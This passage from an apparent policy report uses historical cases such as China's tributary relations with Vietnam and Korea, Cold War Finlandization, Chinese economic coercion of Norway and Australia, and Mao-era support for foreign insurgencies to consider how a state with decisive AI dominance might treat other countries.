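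Tributaries had less freedom in foreign policy than in domestic policy, though the rules were flexible. In principle, a vassal could not conduct its own diplomacy. Koreans cited this principle to turn away Western ships in the nineteenth century, but they had long dealt with Japan and the Ryukyus, and had taken Jurchen chieftains as their own vassals. The hegemon's heaviest demand was for soldiers. In 1619 the Korean court sent an army to join a Ming campaign against the Manchus, over the strong objections of King Kwanghae, who wanted to balance between the two powers. The Manchus destroyed the army, and Korea lost thousands of men.

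### Was there a tributary system?

The standard account comes from John Fairbank, the American historian who wrote the 1941 article with Têng. In that account, the Chinese court treated all foreign relations as tributary, so it had to fit every kind of contact, from spying to peace talks, into a single framework. In a 1968 essay, Fairbank sorted China's foreign relations by whether the court used control, manipulation or attraction, and put Korea under attraction.

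Perdue (2015), in *The Tenacious Tributary System*, rejects the idea that there was a system. Perdue finds varied relationships that mixed trade, military force, diplomacy and ritual, and neighbours who interpreted the rituals in their own way. Larsen adds that neither Chinese nor Korean had a term for "tribute system" at the time. The Qing negotiated the 1689 Treaty of Nerchinsk with Russia as an equal and used Buddhist imagery in letters to Tibetans. With rare exceptions, Western merchants at Canton sent no tribute. *The Strange Journey of the Tributary System* similarly argues that the Mongols and Tibetans had rules for dealing with other peoples that had little to do with Chinese tribute.

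These critics are right that tribute does not describe all of China's foreign relations, but it was one of several ways the empire treated outsiders. Qing statutes set how often each tributary should come and by what route, and Fairbank and Têng tabulated these rules. Korea, Vietnam and the Ryukyus sent missions and accepted investiture for centuries. Even a hegemon that took its methods from Chinese history might therefore offer tributary terms only to some countries.

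### A long peace and two explanations for it

The political scientist David Kang has made the best-known case that the order kept the peace. In *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of a 2010 book, Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: China's invasion of Vietnam (1407–1428) and Japan's invasion of Korea (1592–1598). Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, attribute this peace to a ranking that all the states accepted, based on a shared Confucian outlook.

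The 2018 article tests the argument on Vietnam. Kang and colleagues coded every violent incident between 1365 and 1789 in a history that the Vietnamese court commissioned in 1859. They reason that if Vietnam had feared China, the annals should be full of fortifications, war plans and alliances against it. They found almost none. Vietnam's rulers spent far more effort on rebels and rivals.

| Type of conflict in the Vietnamese annals | Incidents | Years in which it occurred |
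|---|---|---|
| Border skirmish | 18 | 15 |
| Interstate war | 69 | 39 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 56 |
| Contest over who should rule | 89 | 64 |

Elsewhere the article gives 27 years of interstate war instead of 39, but either figure is under a tenth of the period. Most of the war entries come from the two decades of Ming occupation. Vietnam did not ally with its southern neighbour Champa against China either, and Champa asked China for protection from Vietnam.

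These findings are good evidence that the relationship was calm, but much weaker evidence about why. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test whether hierarchy produces peace, because China and Vietnam were in a hierarchy throughout the period. They also set aside why a dominant state would restrain itself and look only at what follows once it does.

Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, accepts that the peace was long but attributes it to Korean and Vietnamese resistance. Chinese dynasties had ruled northern Vietnam and part of Korea in the first millennium, which is one reason both were Confucian. Ambitious emperors kept trying to retake them. The Sui dynasty's campaigns in Korea between 598 and 614 helped to ruin it. Song invasions of Vietnam failed in 981 and 1077, as did Mongol invasions in the 1280s. Hui argues that each dynasty had to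 learn for itself that the losses from conquest were too great, and that peace followed once it had.

Hui also disputes the count. Kang's book lists six major wars but counts only two, because in the other four one side was not a "Sinicized" state, meaning one that had adopted Chinese institutions and culture. This rule excludes the Manchu invasions of Korea and the conquest of Xinjiang. The book also omits a Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788, which would make a third war. Kang's later dataset codes that expedition as a war, which supports Hui on this point, though three wars in 474 years is still very few.

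Most of China's fighting took place elsewhere, on the northern and western frontiers. Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War*, finds that Song and Ming leaders defended when they were weak and expanded when they were strong. "Defense or accommodation was usually the result of insufficient military capabilities," Wang writes (quoted in a review for the Council on Foreign Relations). Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Cultural Realism*, reached a similar view from the Chinese military classics and Ming policy towards the Mongols, and concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between countries than people suppose. China's peaceful reputation may owe something to its historians. Smith, who reviewed Wang's book, notes that the Confucian-educated class who wrote most of China's history systematically played down war.

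Kang could fairly reply that wars against nomads do not show how China treated settled kingdoms that accepted its rank, and the findings are largely compatible. But neither explanation of the peace gives much reason to expect restraint from an AI hegemon. If the emperors held back because Vietnam and Korea could make conquest ruinous, that kind of restraint would disappear once other states could no longer resist. If they held back because the kings shared their view of the world, that condition is missing today, since few governments regard China as the source of civilisation or themselves as its natural inferiors.

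### Vietnam and the Dzungars

When ritual failed and a neighbour defied the emperor, he might invade. Hongwu, the first Ming emperor, promised not to interfere in Vietnam's internal affairs if it paid tribute. He also included Vietnam, along with Korea, Japan and twelve other countries, in a list of places his descendants should not invade. Eight years after his death, his son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam.

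The quarrel began over who should be king. In 1400 a minister, Hồ Quý Ly, deposed the Trần dynasty, whose kings China had formally recognized. A man who said he was a Trần prince asked the Ming for help, and Yongle sent him home with an escort of troops. Hồ's men ambushed the party just over the border. Yongle felt personally deceived, and he sent 215,000 soldiers and annexed Vietnam in 1407.

Ming officials then governed Vietnam as a Chinese province, opening Confucian schools and ordering people to wear Chinese dress. Yongle told his commanders to burn Vietnamese books and smash inscriptions. The occupation ended in 1427, when the rebel leader Lê Lợi destroyed a relief army and the Ming gave up. Lê Lợi immediately offered tribute, and in 1431 the Ming recognised him as king.

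Kang and colleagues call the occupation an anomaly and emphasise that a Vietnamese asked for the original intervention. The request means little, because great powers can usually find somebody to invite them, as the Soviet Union did in 1968 when it had a letter from Czechoslovak hardliners. The claim that the occupation was an anomaly is stronger, since China never again tried to annex Vietnam.

In 1540 the threat of force was enough to make Vietnam's Mạc ruler submit to the Ming. The Mạc and Lê families both claimed the throne, and the Ming massed 100,000 men on the border. The Mạc ruler and forty officials crawled across it bareheaded and gave up a little land. The Ming then withdrew the army and left the Mạc in charge of the territory they controlled, but at a lower rank than the Lê had held.

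The 1788 expedition began as another rescue. The rebel leader Nguyễn Huệ had driven the Lê from the capital, and the king's mother appealed to the Qianlong emperor, who approved a limited expedition that restored the king. Nguyễn Huệ attacked early in 1789 and forced the Qing army back across the Red River. Hui reports that Chinese records put the force at 8,000 men, of whom about 5,000 returned, while Vietnamese records put it at 200,000. Nguyễn Huệ at once sent apologies and tribute, and Qianlong invested him as king in place of the Lê king. When another family took power in 1802, the Qing recognised it too.

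Qianlong evidently cared more about submission than about which dynasty offered it. Every contender was a Confucian monarch, so none of these interventions concerned the type of government. Vietnamese rulers copied Chinese ministries of their own accord. No neighbour was a republic or had a parliament, so the tributary order provides no evidence of whether an emperor would have tolerated a neighbour with a different political system.

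The same emperor treated the Dzungars differently. They were western Mongols with a powerful state in what is now northern Xinjiang, and they had fought the Qing on and off since 1690. In 1755, after a succession struggle split them, Qianlong invaded with the help of a Dzungar noble, Amursana. Qianlong planned to divide the country among four khans under Qing supervision, but Amursana wanted to rule all of it and revolted. Qianlong then ordered his generals to kill the Dzungar men and hand the surviving women and children to other peoples as servants. Wei Yuan, a nineteenth-century Chinese historian, estimated that 40 percent of the Dzungars died of smallpox, Qing troops killed 30 percent, and 20 percent fled. The Qing moved settlers onto the empty land and annexed it.

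The long rivalry explains much of this hatred, and a hegemon with AI dominance would have no such rival. But Qianlong acted when the Dzungars were already broken, so their weakness did not protect them. Like Yongle in Vietnam, he first meant to rule through a local prince and turned to annexation after the locals humiliated him. Lê Lợi's army eventually forced the Ming to return to tribute, but nobody forced the Qing to do the same for the Dzungars. An autocrat with overwhelming AI might also start with modest demands, and if he then escalated, no defeat would force him to return to them.

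### Tianxia and humane authority

Some Chinese thinkers present the old ideas as a better way to run the world. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang revived *tianxia*, "all under heaven", in a 2005 book. He argues that modern politics has no unit larger than the state, so states use international bodies only to bargain over national interests and nobody looks after the world as a whole. His model is the Zhou dynasty, whose kings presided over many small states from about 1046 BCE. He proposes a world institution, not necessarily run by China, that would stand above the states and include everyone, leaving no outsiders to treat as enemies.

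According to The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*, even some of Zhao's Chinese supporters consider the idea beautiful but utopian because it lacks a practical way to get there, and others say it misreads the Zhou. The political scientist William Callahan objects in *Chinese visions of world order* that tianxia amounts to a new hegemony, which would bring back imperial China's hierarchy in modern form. *Whither Chinese IR* cites a related argument by Hun Joon Kim that the "voluntary submission" of the periphery was a myth that hid structural power.

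Zhao's version also lacks the option of staying outside, which Tsiang thought made the old order tolerable. If nothing is foreign, no government's internal affairs are entirely its own business. A tianxia institution under one state's control could justify much more interference than the Qing ever attempted in Korea.

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would keep separate states and asks what kind of leader they should have. Drawing on the ancient philosopher Xunzi, he distinguishes humane authority (*wang*), which wins followers by moral example, from hegemony (*ba*), which relies on strength but keeps its word to allies, and from tyranny, which relies on force alone. Yan wants China to become a humane authority. *Hegemony in Chinese* argues that his proposal repeats the hierarchical thinking it condemns in American hegemony.

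*Hegemony in Chinese* shows that *ba* (hegemony) implies immorality as well as leadership. When Beijing promises never to seek hegemony, it rules out an immoral kind of dominance, so a leader who believed China led by virtue could set the terms for other states without feeling he had broken the promise.

Both theories describe how a leading state ought to behave. Hui's *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism* criticises scholars who infer from phrases in the classics, such as "kingly authority", that Chinese foreign relations were benevolent in practice. The Yongle emperor claimed to rule by the Confucian classics, but he annexed Vietnam.

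### From a dynasty to a party-state

Chinese leaders invoke this history. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, finds that every leader from Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping has said that China has not invaded other countries, bullied them or sought hegemony in the past, and never will. The claim about the past is false. Hui quotes Premier Zhou Enlai admitting to Henry Kissinger in 1971 that China had "an expansionist tradition" and had committed aggression against Vietnam, Burma and Korea. Zhou said that the new China would behave differently because it was socialist, whereas recent defence white papers credit both socialism and a traditional love of harmony. Because the promise has stayed the same while the reasons for it have changed, it is probably less reliable than either reason would suggest. Ford (2016), in *Realpolitik with Chinese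 Characteristics*, judges that calculations of cost and opportunity matter most behind the language of harmony.

The party also has a motive that the emperors lacked, because it has much more to fear from foreign examples than the Qing did. A Korean king ruled by the same principles as the emperor, so his rule did not undermine the emperor's. But the CCP tells its citizens that only the party can keep China strong and orderly, and the prosperous democracies in Taiwan and South Korea are evidence against that. Boix found the same fear of foreign examples in the Holy Alliance, and it drove the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia.

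Nationalism has also changed China's borders and how it rules within them. The Qing ruled Manchus, Mongols, Tibetans and Han Chinese through different institutions, and their authority weakened gradually beyond the provinces. *Ecologies of Empire* (Perdue, 2013) describes the change since then as a shift from Qing cosmopolitanism to modern nationalism. The People's Republic has fixed borders, which include Xinjiang and Tibet but not Korea or Vietnam, and the party rules fully everywhere inside them. This should protect countries that Beijing recognises as foreign, but it endangers any place that Beijing regards as Chinese.

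Emperors also lacked the means to interfere much. The Qing governed several hundred million people with about 20,000 civil officials, and an embassy from Vietnam travelled for months. The CCP has about 100 million members and branches in villages, companies and universities, and it can follow events in a foreign capital minute by minute. In a modern tributary order, the hegemon could demand much more than a kowtow and the use of its calendar. For instance, it could require other governments to depend on its AI.

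Late Qing policy in Korea shows what may happen when a dynasty acquires such reach. Eleven years after saying that it had never interfered there, the Qing government sent 3,000 troops to put down a mutiny in Seoul, and its soldiers occupied the city for three years, although the Korean king had paid tribute every year. It stationed diplomats in the capital and the ports, sent gunboats, built and ran the first overland telegraph line to the outside world, lent the Korean court money and became involved in its finances. Larsen calls this modern imperialism, almost without precedent in the earlier relationship, even though the tribute missions continued as before. Steamships and telegraphs had made Korea easier to control, while Japan and the Western powers had made control more urgent. A hegemon with AI dominance would also find control easier but would not face such rivals, so we cannot tell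 from this case what it would do.

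## Controlling a region without changing its governments

The Qing tightened their hold on Korea in the 1880s to keep out Japan and the Western powers, which tribute missions could not do. Keeping rivals out is central to a sphere of influence. In principle, the governments inside one can run their own countries as they like. Finland's experience after 1944 and China's recent treatment of its critics show how much of that freedom they have in practice.

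### Exclusion and alignment

*Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence* (O'Rourke and Shifrinson, 2022) defines a sphere of influence as territory where one powerful state has dominant influence over the foreign policy of weaker states and tries to keep other great powers from becoming deeply involved. The powerful state may tolerate a rival's trade or cultural contacts there, as long as these do not change the weaker states' foreign policy. It does not need to sign an agreement, provided that each power understands where its own influence ends.

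Rank matters much less in a modern sphere of influence than in a tributary order. The members are usually still formally equal, and the leading power often denies having a sphere. The leading power also doesn't need to impose a regime, since it can control a country's alliances whether a king, a parliament or a general governs it.

*Understanding spheres of influence in international politics* (Jackson, 2019) argues that a sphere of influence consists of practices of control and exclusion that can occur within an empire, a hegemonic order or an alliance, and so is not a separate kind of hierarchy. The Soviet Union, for example, had a sphere of influence in Eastern Europe and also imposed governments there. On this view, calling a region a sphere of influence tells us little until we know what the dominant power controls.

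### Finland's bargain with Moscow

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War, the second time alongside Germany. Under the armistice of September 1944, it gave up 11 percent of its territory (Cotta 2022, *The Evolution of Finnish-Russian Relations from 1917 to the Present*). It also leased the Soviets a naval base at Porkkala, about ten miles from Helsinki, and paid reparations that averaged more than 2 percent of national output a year until 1952. A Soviet-led commission supervised the country until 1947, but Finland kept its constitution.

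Early in 1948 Stalin asked Finland for a treaty like those he had just signed with Hungary and Romania, which required political consultation at all times and automatic military help in war. The Finnish president, Juho Paasikivi, was a conservative who believed that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Leningrad from an attack through Finland. He negotiated a narrower treaty. If Germany or one of its allies attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland, the Finns would fight within their own borders, with Soviet help only if both governments agreed. Each side promised not to join an alliance against the other, and the preamble recognised Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts.

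On paper this was a pure sphere of influence, with no clause about how Finland should govern itself. Its effects on Finnish foreign policy went well beyond the text. The Finns had already turned down Marshall Plan money in 1947 because of Soviet objections. In 1970 they withdrew at the last minute from a planned customs union with the other Nordic countries. They signed a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973, but paired it with an agreement with the Soviet bloc's trade organisation. Finnish governments stayed officially silent when Soviet troops invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, but they refused Soviet proposals for joint military exercises in 1974 and 1978.

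### Cabinets, presidents and newspapers

*"Finlandization" in Action* (1972), a study by the Central Intelligence Agency analyst Carolyn Ekedahl, describes how Soviet influence also reached into Finnish politics. In 1958 the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a five-party coalition that left out the communists and included the Conservatives. Moscow withdrew its ambassador, cut off crude oil and delayed trade agreements. Trade between the two countries fell by 20 percent, and the government resigned within months. After that, Finnish parties didn't try to govern without Soviet approval. When voters swung clearly to the right in 1970, Moscow signaled that it would dislike a change of coalition, and the same parties returned to office.

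The presidency followed a similar pattern. Several parties united behind Olavi Honka to challenge President Urho Kekkonen, Paasikivi's successor, in the 1962 election. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet foreign ministry sent a note asking for military talks about a possible West German attack, as Holsti (1964) recounts in *Strategy and Techniques of Influence in Soviet-Finnish Relations*. Kekkonen met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and settled the matter. Honka withdrew, and Kekkonen won easily. In 1973 parliament extended Kekkonen's term without an election, and he stayed in office until 1982.

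Finnish newspapers remained free of state censorship but avoided offending Moscow. In the 1970s a leading Helsinki publisher declined to publish Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, although it had published an earlier book of his in 1963. The Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939 gradually became taboo in public discussion, and schoolbooks changed accordingly. *The Silent Estate?*, English Phrasings' review of Esko Salminen's history of the Finnish press, gives a more sympathetic account of the silence, in which many editors thought that if they censored themselves, nobody else would have a reason to.

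Soviet power still had clear limits. Ekedahl judged that Moscow could block a party or politician far more easily than it could choose one, and that it had comparatively little influence over domestic legislation. Communists won up to a fifth of the vote and joined coalitions from 1966, but other parties kept them away from the army and the security police. Finns still chose their parliament in contested elections, though they lost part of the power to decide which of the people they elected would govern.

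Holmila and Ahonen argue in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that the limits on Finland came mostly from the Finns themselves, not from Moscow. Paasikivi had kept a Social Democratic government in office despite constant Soviet criticism, whereas Kekkonen gave way quickly to Soviet pressure in 1958 over a cabinet he also disliked. He then made good relations with Moscow depend on him personally and treated his critics as disloyal. Some historians suspect that he arranged the 1961 note with the Soviets, though others reject this. Holmila and Ahonen think Finland could have refused the Soviet bloc's trade agreement in 1973 and suffered little.

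They may be right about 1973, but nobody tried it, and the oil cut-off of 1958 had given Finns good reason to be cautious. The two explanations are compatible. Ekedahl found that Moscow seldom had to use its economic leverage and never used force against Finland after the war, because the possibility of either had created a habit of compliance, which ambitious politicians could use against one another. A hegemon can end up with much more influence over a country's domestic politics than it demanded.

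### Why Finland was not Poland

Finland escaped Poland's fate, but not because Stalin thought better of its politicians. The communist-led alliance became the largest group in parliament in March 1945, with 51 of the 200 seats, and a communist ran the interior ministry and the state police. Takeovers further south had begun the same way.

However, the Red Army had not occupied most of Finland, whereas in Poland it was everywhere and Soviet police could arrest anyone who resisted. When rumours of a coup spread in the spring of 1948, Paasikivi brought enough troops to Helsinki to overwhelm the communist-controlled police. Ekedahl believed that the communists really had planned a coup, but the US Library of Congress's Country Studies says it is unclear whether one was imminent. In the July election the communist-led group fell to 38 seats, even though Moscow had cancelled half the outstanding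 reparations to help it and had fired the big guns of its Porkkala base, apparently to frighten voters. The other parties then formed a government without the communists.

Geography also helped Finland. German armies had invaded Russia through Poland, and the supply lines to Soviet forces in Germany ran across it, while Finland lay off to one side. Seizing Finland would also have meant another war with a country that had already fought the Red Army to a standstill, and might have pushed neutral Sweden into NATO, the Western alliance.

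Most of these protections would do little against a state with a decisive lead in AI. It could defeat the Finnish army quickly, and Sweden would have no rival alliance to join. The only protection left might be that such a state would have less need of Finland's obedience, because no enemy could attack the dominant state through Finnish territory.

Finland is also evidence that an autocracy can tolerate a free country next door, which Boix's account of the Holy Alliance makes doubtful. The Soviet Union tolerated a prosperous democracy on its border for more than forty years, even though people in Soviet Estonia could pick up Finnish television. This suggests that fear of foreign examples does not always lead to intervention, but Finland rarely criticised Moscow.

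### China's punishments

China has no settled sphere of this kind, but since 2010 it has repeatedly used its market to punish governments that displeased it.

| Country | What Beijing objected to | What Beijing did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2010–2016 | The Nobel Peace Prize for Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident | Froze political contacts and obstructed salmon imports | Norway's share of the Chinese salmon market fell from about 90 percent to 30 percent by 2013. In 2016 Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. |
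| South Korea, 2016–2017 | An American missile-defence system on Korean soil | Stopped group tours and shut most Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that supplied the site | Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million to 4 million in a year. Seoul kept the system but said it would not add more. |
| Australia, from 2020 | A call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, among other things | Put heavy duties on barley and wine and blocked timber, lobster and coal | Canberra kept its main policies, and Beijing lifted most of the measures in 2023 and 2024. |
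| Lithuania, from 2021 | A "Taiwanese" representative office in Vilnius | Blocked Lithuanian goods at customs and pressed multinationals to drop Lithuanian parts | Direct exports to China almost stopped, but they had been only about 1 percent of Lithuania's total. |

The Korean case comes closest to an ordinary sphere of influence. Seoul also said it would not join the American missile-defence network or form a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. All of this concerned alignment, and Beijing did not try to change how South Korea governed itself. The quarrel with Lithuania was also about foreign policy, at least in form, since it concerned relations with Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Beijing went further with Norway, punishing it for a decision made by the Nobel committee, which is independent of the Norwegian government.

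Australia's case gives the fullest account of what displeases Beijing. On 17 November 2020, Chinese embassy officials gave Australian reporters a list of fourteen grievances (Collinson and Laurenceson 2020). Five concern Australia's conduct abroad: the COVID-19 inquiry, siding with the United States, accusations of cyberattacks, and statements about the South China Sea and about Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Six concern laws and official decisions inside Australia, such as blocked investments, a law against foreign interference and the exclusion of the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The last three concern speech: critical news reports, remarks by members of parliament, and government money for a research institute that criticised China.

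Rush Doshi, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, concluded that Beijing now holds countries responsible for their free civil societies and uses economic punishment over other issues as well as its core interests (quoted in The China Project, *The 14 sins of Australia*, 2020). China's ambassador later denied that the list of fourteen grievances was ever a set of demands (Tillett, *Protesters disrupt Chinese envoy's speech*). But an embassy official had reportedly said at the time that relations might recover if Australia changed some of the listed positions (The Standard, *Australia says will stand up for values in face of Chinese*). Collinson and Laurenceson thought the list was most likely a warning to other countries. No Australian government could have satisfied Beijing on all fourteen points without restraining its own press and parliament.

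The punishment did little damage to Australia's total exports. In the year to October 2020, goods exports to China fell by 1.3 percent, while those to the rest of the world fell by 11.9 percent in the pandemic. China's share reached a record 40.6 percent, mainly because its steel mills kept buying Australian iron ore. These figures predate the wine duties, which began that November, but they still suggest that Beijing was unwilling to harm China's own economy to punish Australia. That restraint would disappear if China no longer needed anything from Australia.

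China also puts pressure on people and companies abroad without going through their governments. In January 2018 it made the hotel chain Marriott close its Chinese website for a week because a customer survey had listed Tibet and Taiwan as countries. Marriott then dismissed an employee in Nebraska who had "liked" a Tibetan group's post about the survey. That April, China's aviation regulator told 36 foreign airlines to change how they referred to Taiwan. In October 2019 Chinese state television stopped showing American basketball after the manager of the Houston Rockets tweeted in support of protesters in Hong Kong. Exiles face more serious threats, as in July 2023, when the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million each for eight activists living abroad and later questioned some of their relatives.

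The usual definition of a sphere of influence concerns relations between states, so none of this fits it. The companies' behavior resembles the self-censorship of Finnish editors, except that the companies were worried about sales rather than national independence.

### The American version

For most of the past century, American leaders condemned spheres of influence. O'Rourke and Shifrinson trace the objection from Woodrow Wilson to Antony Blinken, who as secretary of state consigned the idea "to the dustbin of history". They also point out that the United States has had a sphere of its own in Latin America since the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which it told European powers to stay out. This sphere helped protect new republics from recolonisation and may partly explain why they have fought so few wars with one another, but the United States often intervened in them.

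The Trump administration now claims this sphere openly. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, it promises to "reassert and enforce the Monroe Doctrine" and to stop outside competitors from placing forces or owning vital assets in the Americas (both passages are quoted in the London Review of Books' *Detrimental Outside Influence*). Chatham House's *The 'Trump Corollary' in the US security strategy brings a new focus* (2025) reads the document as calling for American political, economic, commercial and military control of the hemisphere, which is far more than a veto over alliances. Berg and McKinley, writing in *Experts React* when the strategy appeared, introduced it as more a statement of ambitions than a plan for action.

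On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. President Trump said the United States would "run" the country for a time, but in the following weeks his administration left most of Maduro's government in place under his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. It pressed her for access to oil and a break with rival powers, but did not insist on early elections.

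Wanting a sphere of influence is therefore weak evidence of a specifically autocratic ambition. Complaints about another country's newspapers and members of parliament are stronger evidence, because a government that tolerates critics at home has less reason to pursue them abroad.

### Where would the sphere end?

O'Rourke and Shifrinson describe the edge of a sphere of influence as the point beyond which other states are willing and able to challenge the dominant power. The Soviet sphere ended in the middle of Germany because American troops stood on the other side. If no state could challenge the dominant power anywhere, only that power's own interests would limit its sphere.

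Some of those interests would shrink. O'Rourke and Shifrinson credit spheres with creating buffer zones, making red lines clear and giving great powers something to bargain with, but these benefits matter only when there is more than one great power. Other interests are not tied to a region, since a rival AI project, a new biological weapon or an embarrassing exile could appear in any country. A dominant AI power might therefore define its sphere by subject instead of territory, controlling a few matters everywhere and leaving the rest alone.

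One could object that this would amount to a world government. If the hegemon forbade every other state to develop advanced AI, it would have to watch chip factories, inspect data centres, keep track of researchers and punish offenders. It would be making binding rules for all countries, and no country could leave. A small country in a global sphere would also have no other country to turn to. Finland, by contrast, sold most of its exports to the West, and Moscow had to consider how Sweden would react to an invasion.

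The objection is sound, but a world government could still be a limited one. The hegemon might care intensely about a few subjects and hardly at all about taxes, schools, religion or who wins elections. China's conduct provides some support for this. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss finds that Beijing presses hardest on questions central to the party's legitimacy at home, such as Taiwan, and is more flexible on peripheral ones, such as United Nations peacekeeping (APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy* summarises her argument). Beijing has also compromised over some borders.

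How much freedom this would leave depends on which subjects are on the list. A ban on certain weapons and AI systems would be intrusive for laboratories and power companies, but most citizens might barely notice it. A ban on hostility towards the hegemon would restrict many more people, because it would apply to what they say in newspapers, classrooms, parliaments and election campaigns. Moscow expected this kind of restraint from Finland, and Beijing complained that Australia did not show it. Local politicians would also have reason to stretch the ban to cover their rivals, as Kekkonen's supporters did when they called his opponents anti-Soviet.

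## Non-interference in Chinese foreign-policy doctrine

Chinese leaders have repeatedly said since 1954 that no state may interfere in how another is governed. Beijing's complaints about Australian newspapers and members of parliament seem to conflict with that principle. If a dominant China followed it, other countries would keep their political systems, including democratic ones. But Mao Zedong's government broke it on a large scale, and no Chinese government has applied it to places it regards as part of China.

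### The Five Principles

China and India set out the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence in a treaty of 29 April 1954. The principles are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. *Agreement between the Republic of India and the People's Republic of China* (People's Daily, 1954) reproduces the full treaty. Most of it concerns trade and pilgrimage, such as the towns where merchants could trade and the six mountain passes they could cross.

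The treaty calls Tibet the "Tibet Region of China". Chinese troops had entered Tibet in 1950, and by signing the treaty India, which had inherited British privileges there, accepted Chinese rule. Non-interference therefore limited India's role in Tibet at least as much as it protected India from Chinese interference. The treaty lapsed in 1962 after eight years, a few months before the two countries fought a border war. The Five Principles could not prevent the war because each side believed it was defending its own territory.

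In 1954 the People's Republic was weak, the United States did not recognise it, and Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations. A rule against interference offered such a government some protection and restricted it little. China has kept the rule as it has grown stronger, and the Five Principles are now in its constitution. In *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, a speech for their seventieth anniversary, Xi (2024) called non-interference a "golden rule" and promised that China would not seek hegemony when it became strong.

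### Deng's promise at the United Nations

The best-known version of that promise is fifty years older. Deng Xiaoping, then a vice-premier and later China's leader, made it to the UN General Assembly on 10 April 1974, in a speech whose drafting he personally directed, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. "China is not a superpower, nor will she ever seek to be one," he said (Deng, 1974, *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People’s Republic of China*). He added that if China ever did play the tyrant, the people of the world should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it.

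Deng defined a superpower by its conduct, as an imperialist country that subjects others everywhere to "aggression, interference, control, subversion or plunder" and strives for world hegemony. By this definition, a China with an overwhelming lead in AI could still deny being a superpower if it did none of these things or described them as something else.

Deng also tied the promise to socialism. He argued that a big socialist country would become a superpower if capitalism returned, and that China was preventing this through the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. The party condemned the Cultural Revolution in 1981 and then built a largely market economy, so the safeguard Deng named no longer exists. In 1978 Deng said that if China acted "like an overlord" and gave orders to the world, it would cease to be a socialist country.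 This standard is demanding if outsiders apply it, as Deng did when he accused the Soviet Union of socialism in words and imperialism in deeds. It is much weaker if Chinese leaders apply it to themselves, because they can reason that a socialist country's actions cannot be hegemonic.

In the speech, Deng came close to renouncing most of the outcomes this report considers. He opposed spheres of influence in any part of the world, condemned the Soviet occupation of Czechoslovakia, and said the people of developing countries had the right to choose their own social and economic systems. But he also praised armed struggles against colonial or white-minority rule in Mozambique, Angola and Zimbabwe, and ended by saying "the people want revolution". Many other governments supported those struggles. Deng did not mention the communist guerrillas China was then helping against independent governments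 in Burma, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Exporting revolution under Mao

Mao's government reconciled this help with the Five Principles by separating relations between states from relations between parties. The Chinese state could have correct diplomatic relations with a foreign government while the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) supported the rebels trying to overthrow it. In a public letter to the Soviet party in June 1963, the CCP argued that peaceful coexistence applied to relations between countries with different social systems, but not to relations between oppressed and oppressor nations. Two years later the defence minister, Lin Biao, predicted that revolutions in Asia, Africa and Latin America would surround the rich countries, as Mao's peasant armies had surrounded China's cities.

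Burma was the most direct case. It had endorsed the Five Principles jointly with China in June 1954. Relations collapsed in 1967, when crowds in Rangoon attacked Chinese residents after a dispute over students wearing Mao badges. On 1 January 1968, Burmese communists whom China had armed and trained crossed the border from Yunnan, with Chinese volunteers among them. They eventually held about 20,000 square kilometres of the north-east and had an army of well over 10,000.

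Elsewhere in the region, Beijing relied more on money, training and propaganda. Chin Peng, the leader of the Malayan communists, lived in Beijing from 1961, and his party's radio station broadcast from Hunan province. Malaysia and China established diplomatic relations on 31 May 1974, seven weeks after Deng's speech, and promised not to interfere in each other's affairs, but the broadcasts continued for seven more years. Thai communists had a similar station in Yunnan and a guerrilla force of about 10,000 at its height. China also trained fighters from Africa and Latin America, including Abimael Guzmán, who later led the Shining Path insurgency in Peru.

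The worst consequences were in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge won a civil war in April 1975 with Chinese support, and China then supplied roughly 90 percent of their foreign aid. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in less than four years of their rule. China helped keep the regime in power but, unlike the Soviet Union in Poland, had not installed it with its own army.

No complete figure exists for the cost of China's aid to foreign rebels, because much of it went through party and military channels. Foreign aid of all kinds took about 6 percent of Chinese government spending in the early 1970s, a very large share for such a poor country. Most of it went to friendly governments, especially North Vietnam, where about 320,000 Chinese soldiers served between 1965 and 1969, building roads and manning anti-aircraft guns. Rebels received much less, but enough to sustain wars in several countries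 for a decade or more.

Beijing stopped supporting the rebels mainly because they had become an obstacle to its other aims. By the late 1970s it feared the Soviet Union and Moscow's ally Vietnam most, and it wanted help from the governments that the guerrillas were fighting. When Deng visited Singapore in November 1978, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew asked him to end the rebels' radio broadcasts. Vietnam invaded Cambodia the next month, and China needed routes through Thailand to supply the retreating Khmer Rouge. The Thai communists' station stopped broadcasting in July 1979. Deng told the Malayan communist leader, Chin Peng, to close his party's station, which made its last broadcast in June 1981. Aid to the Burmese communists shrank during the 1980s, and their army mutinied and broke up in 1989.

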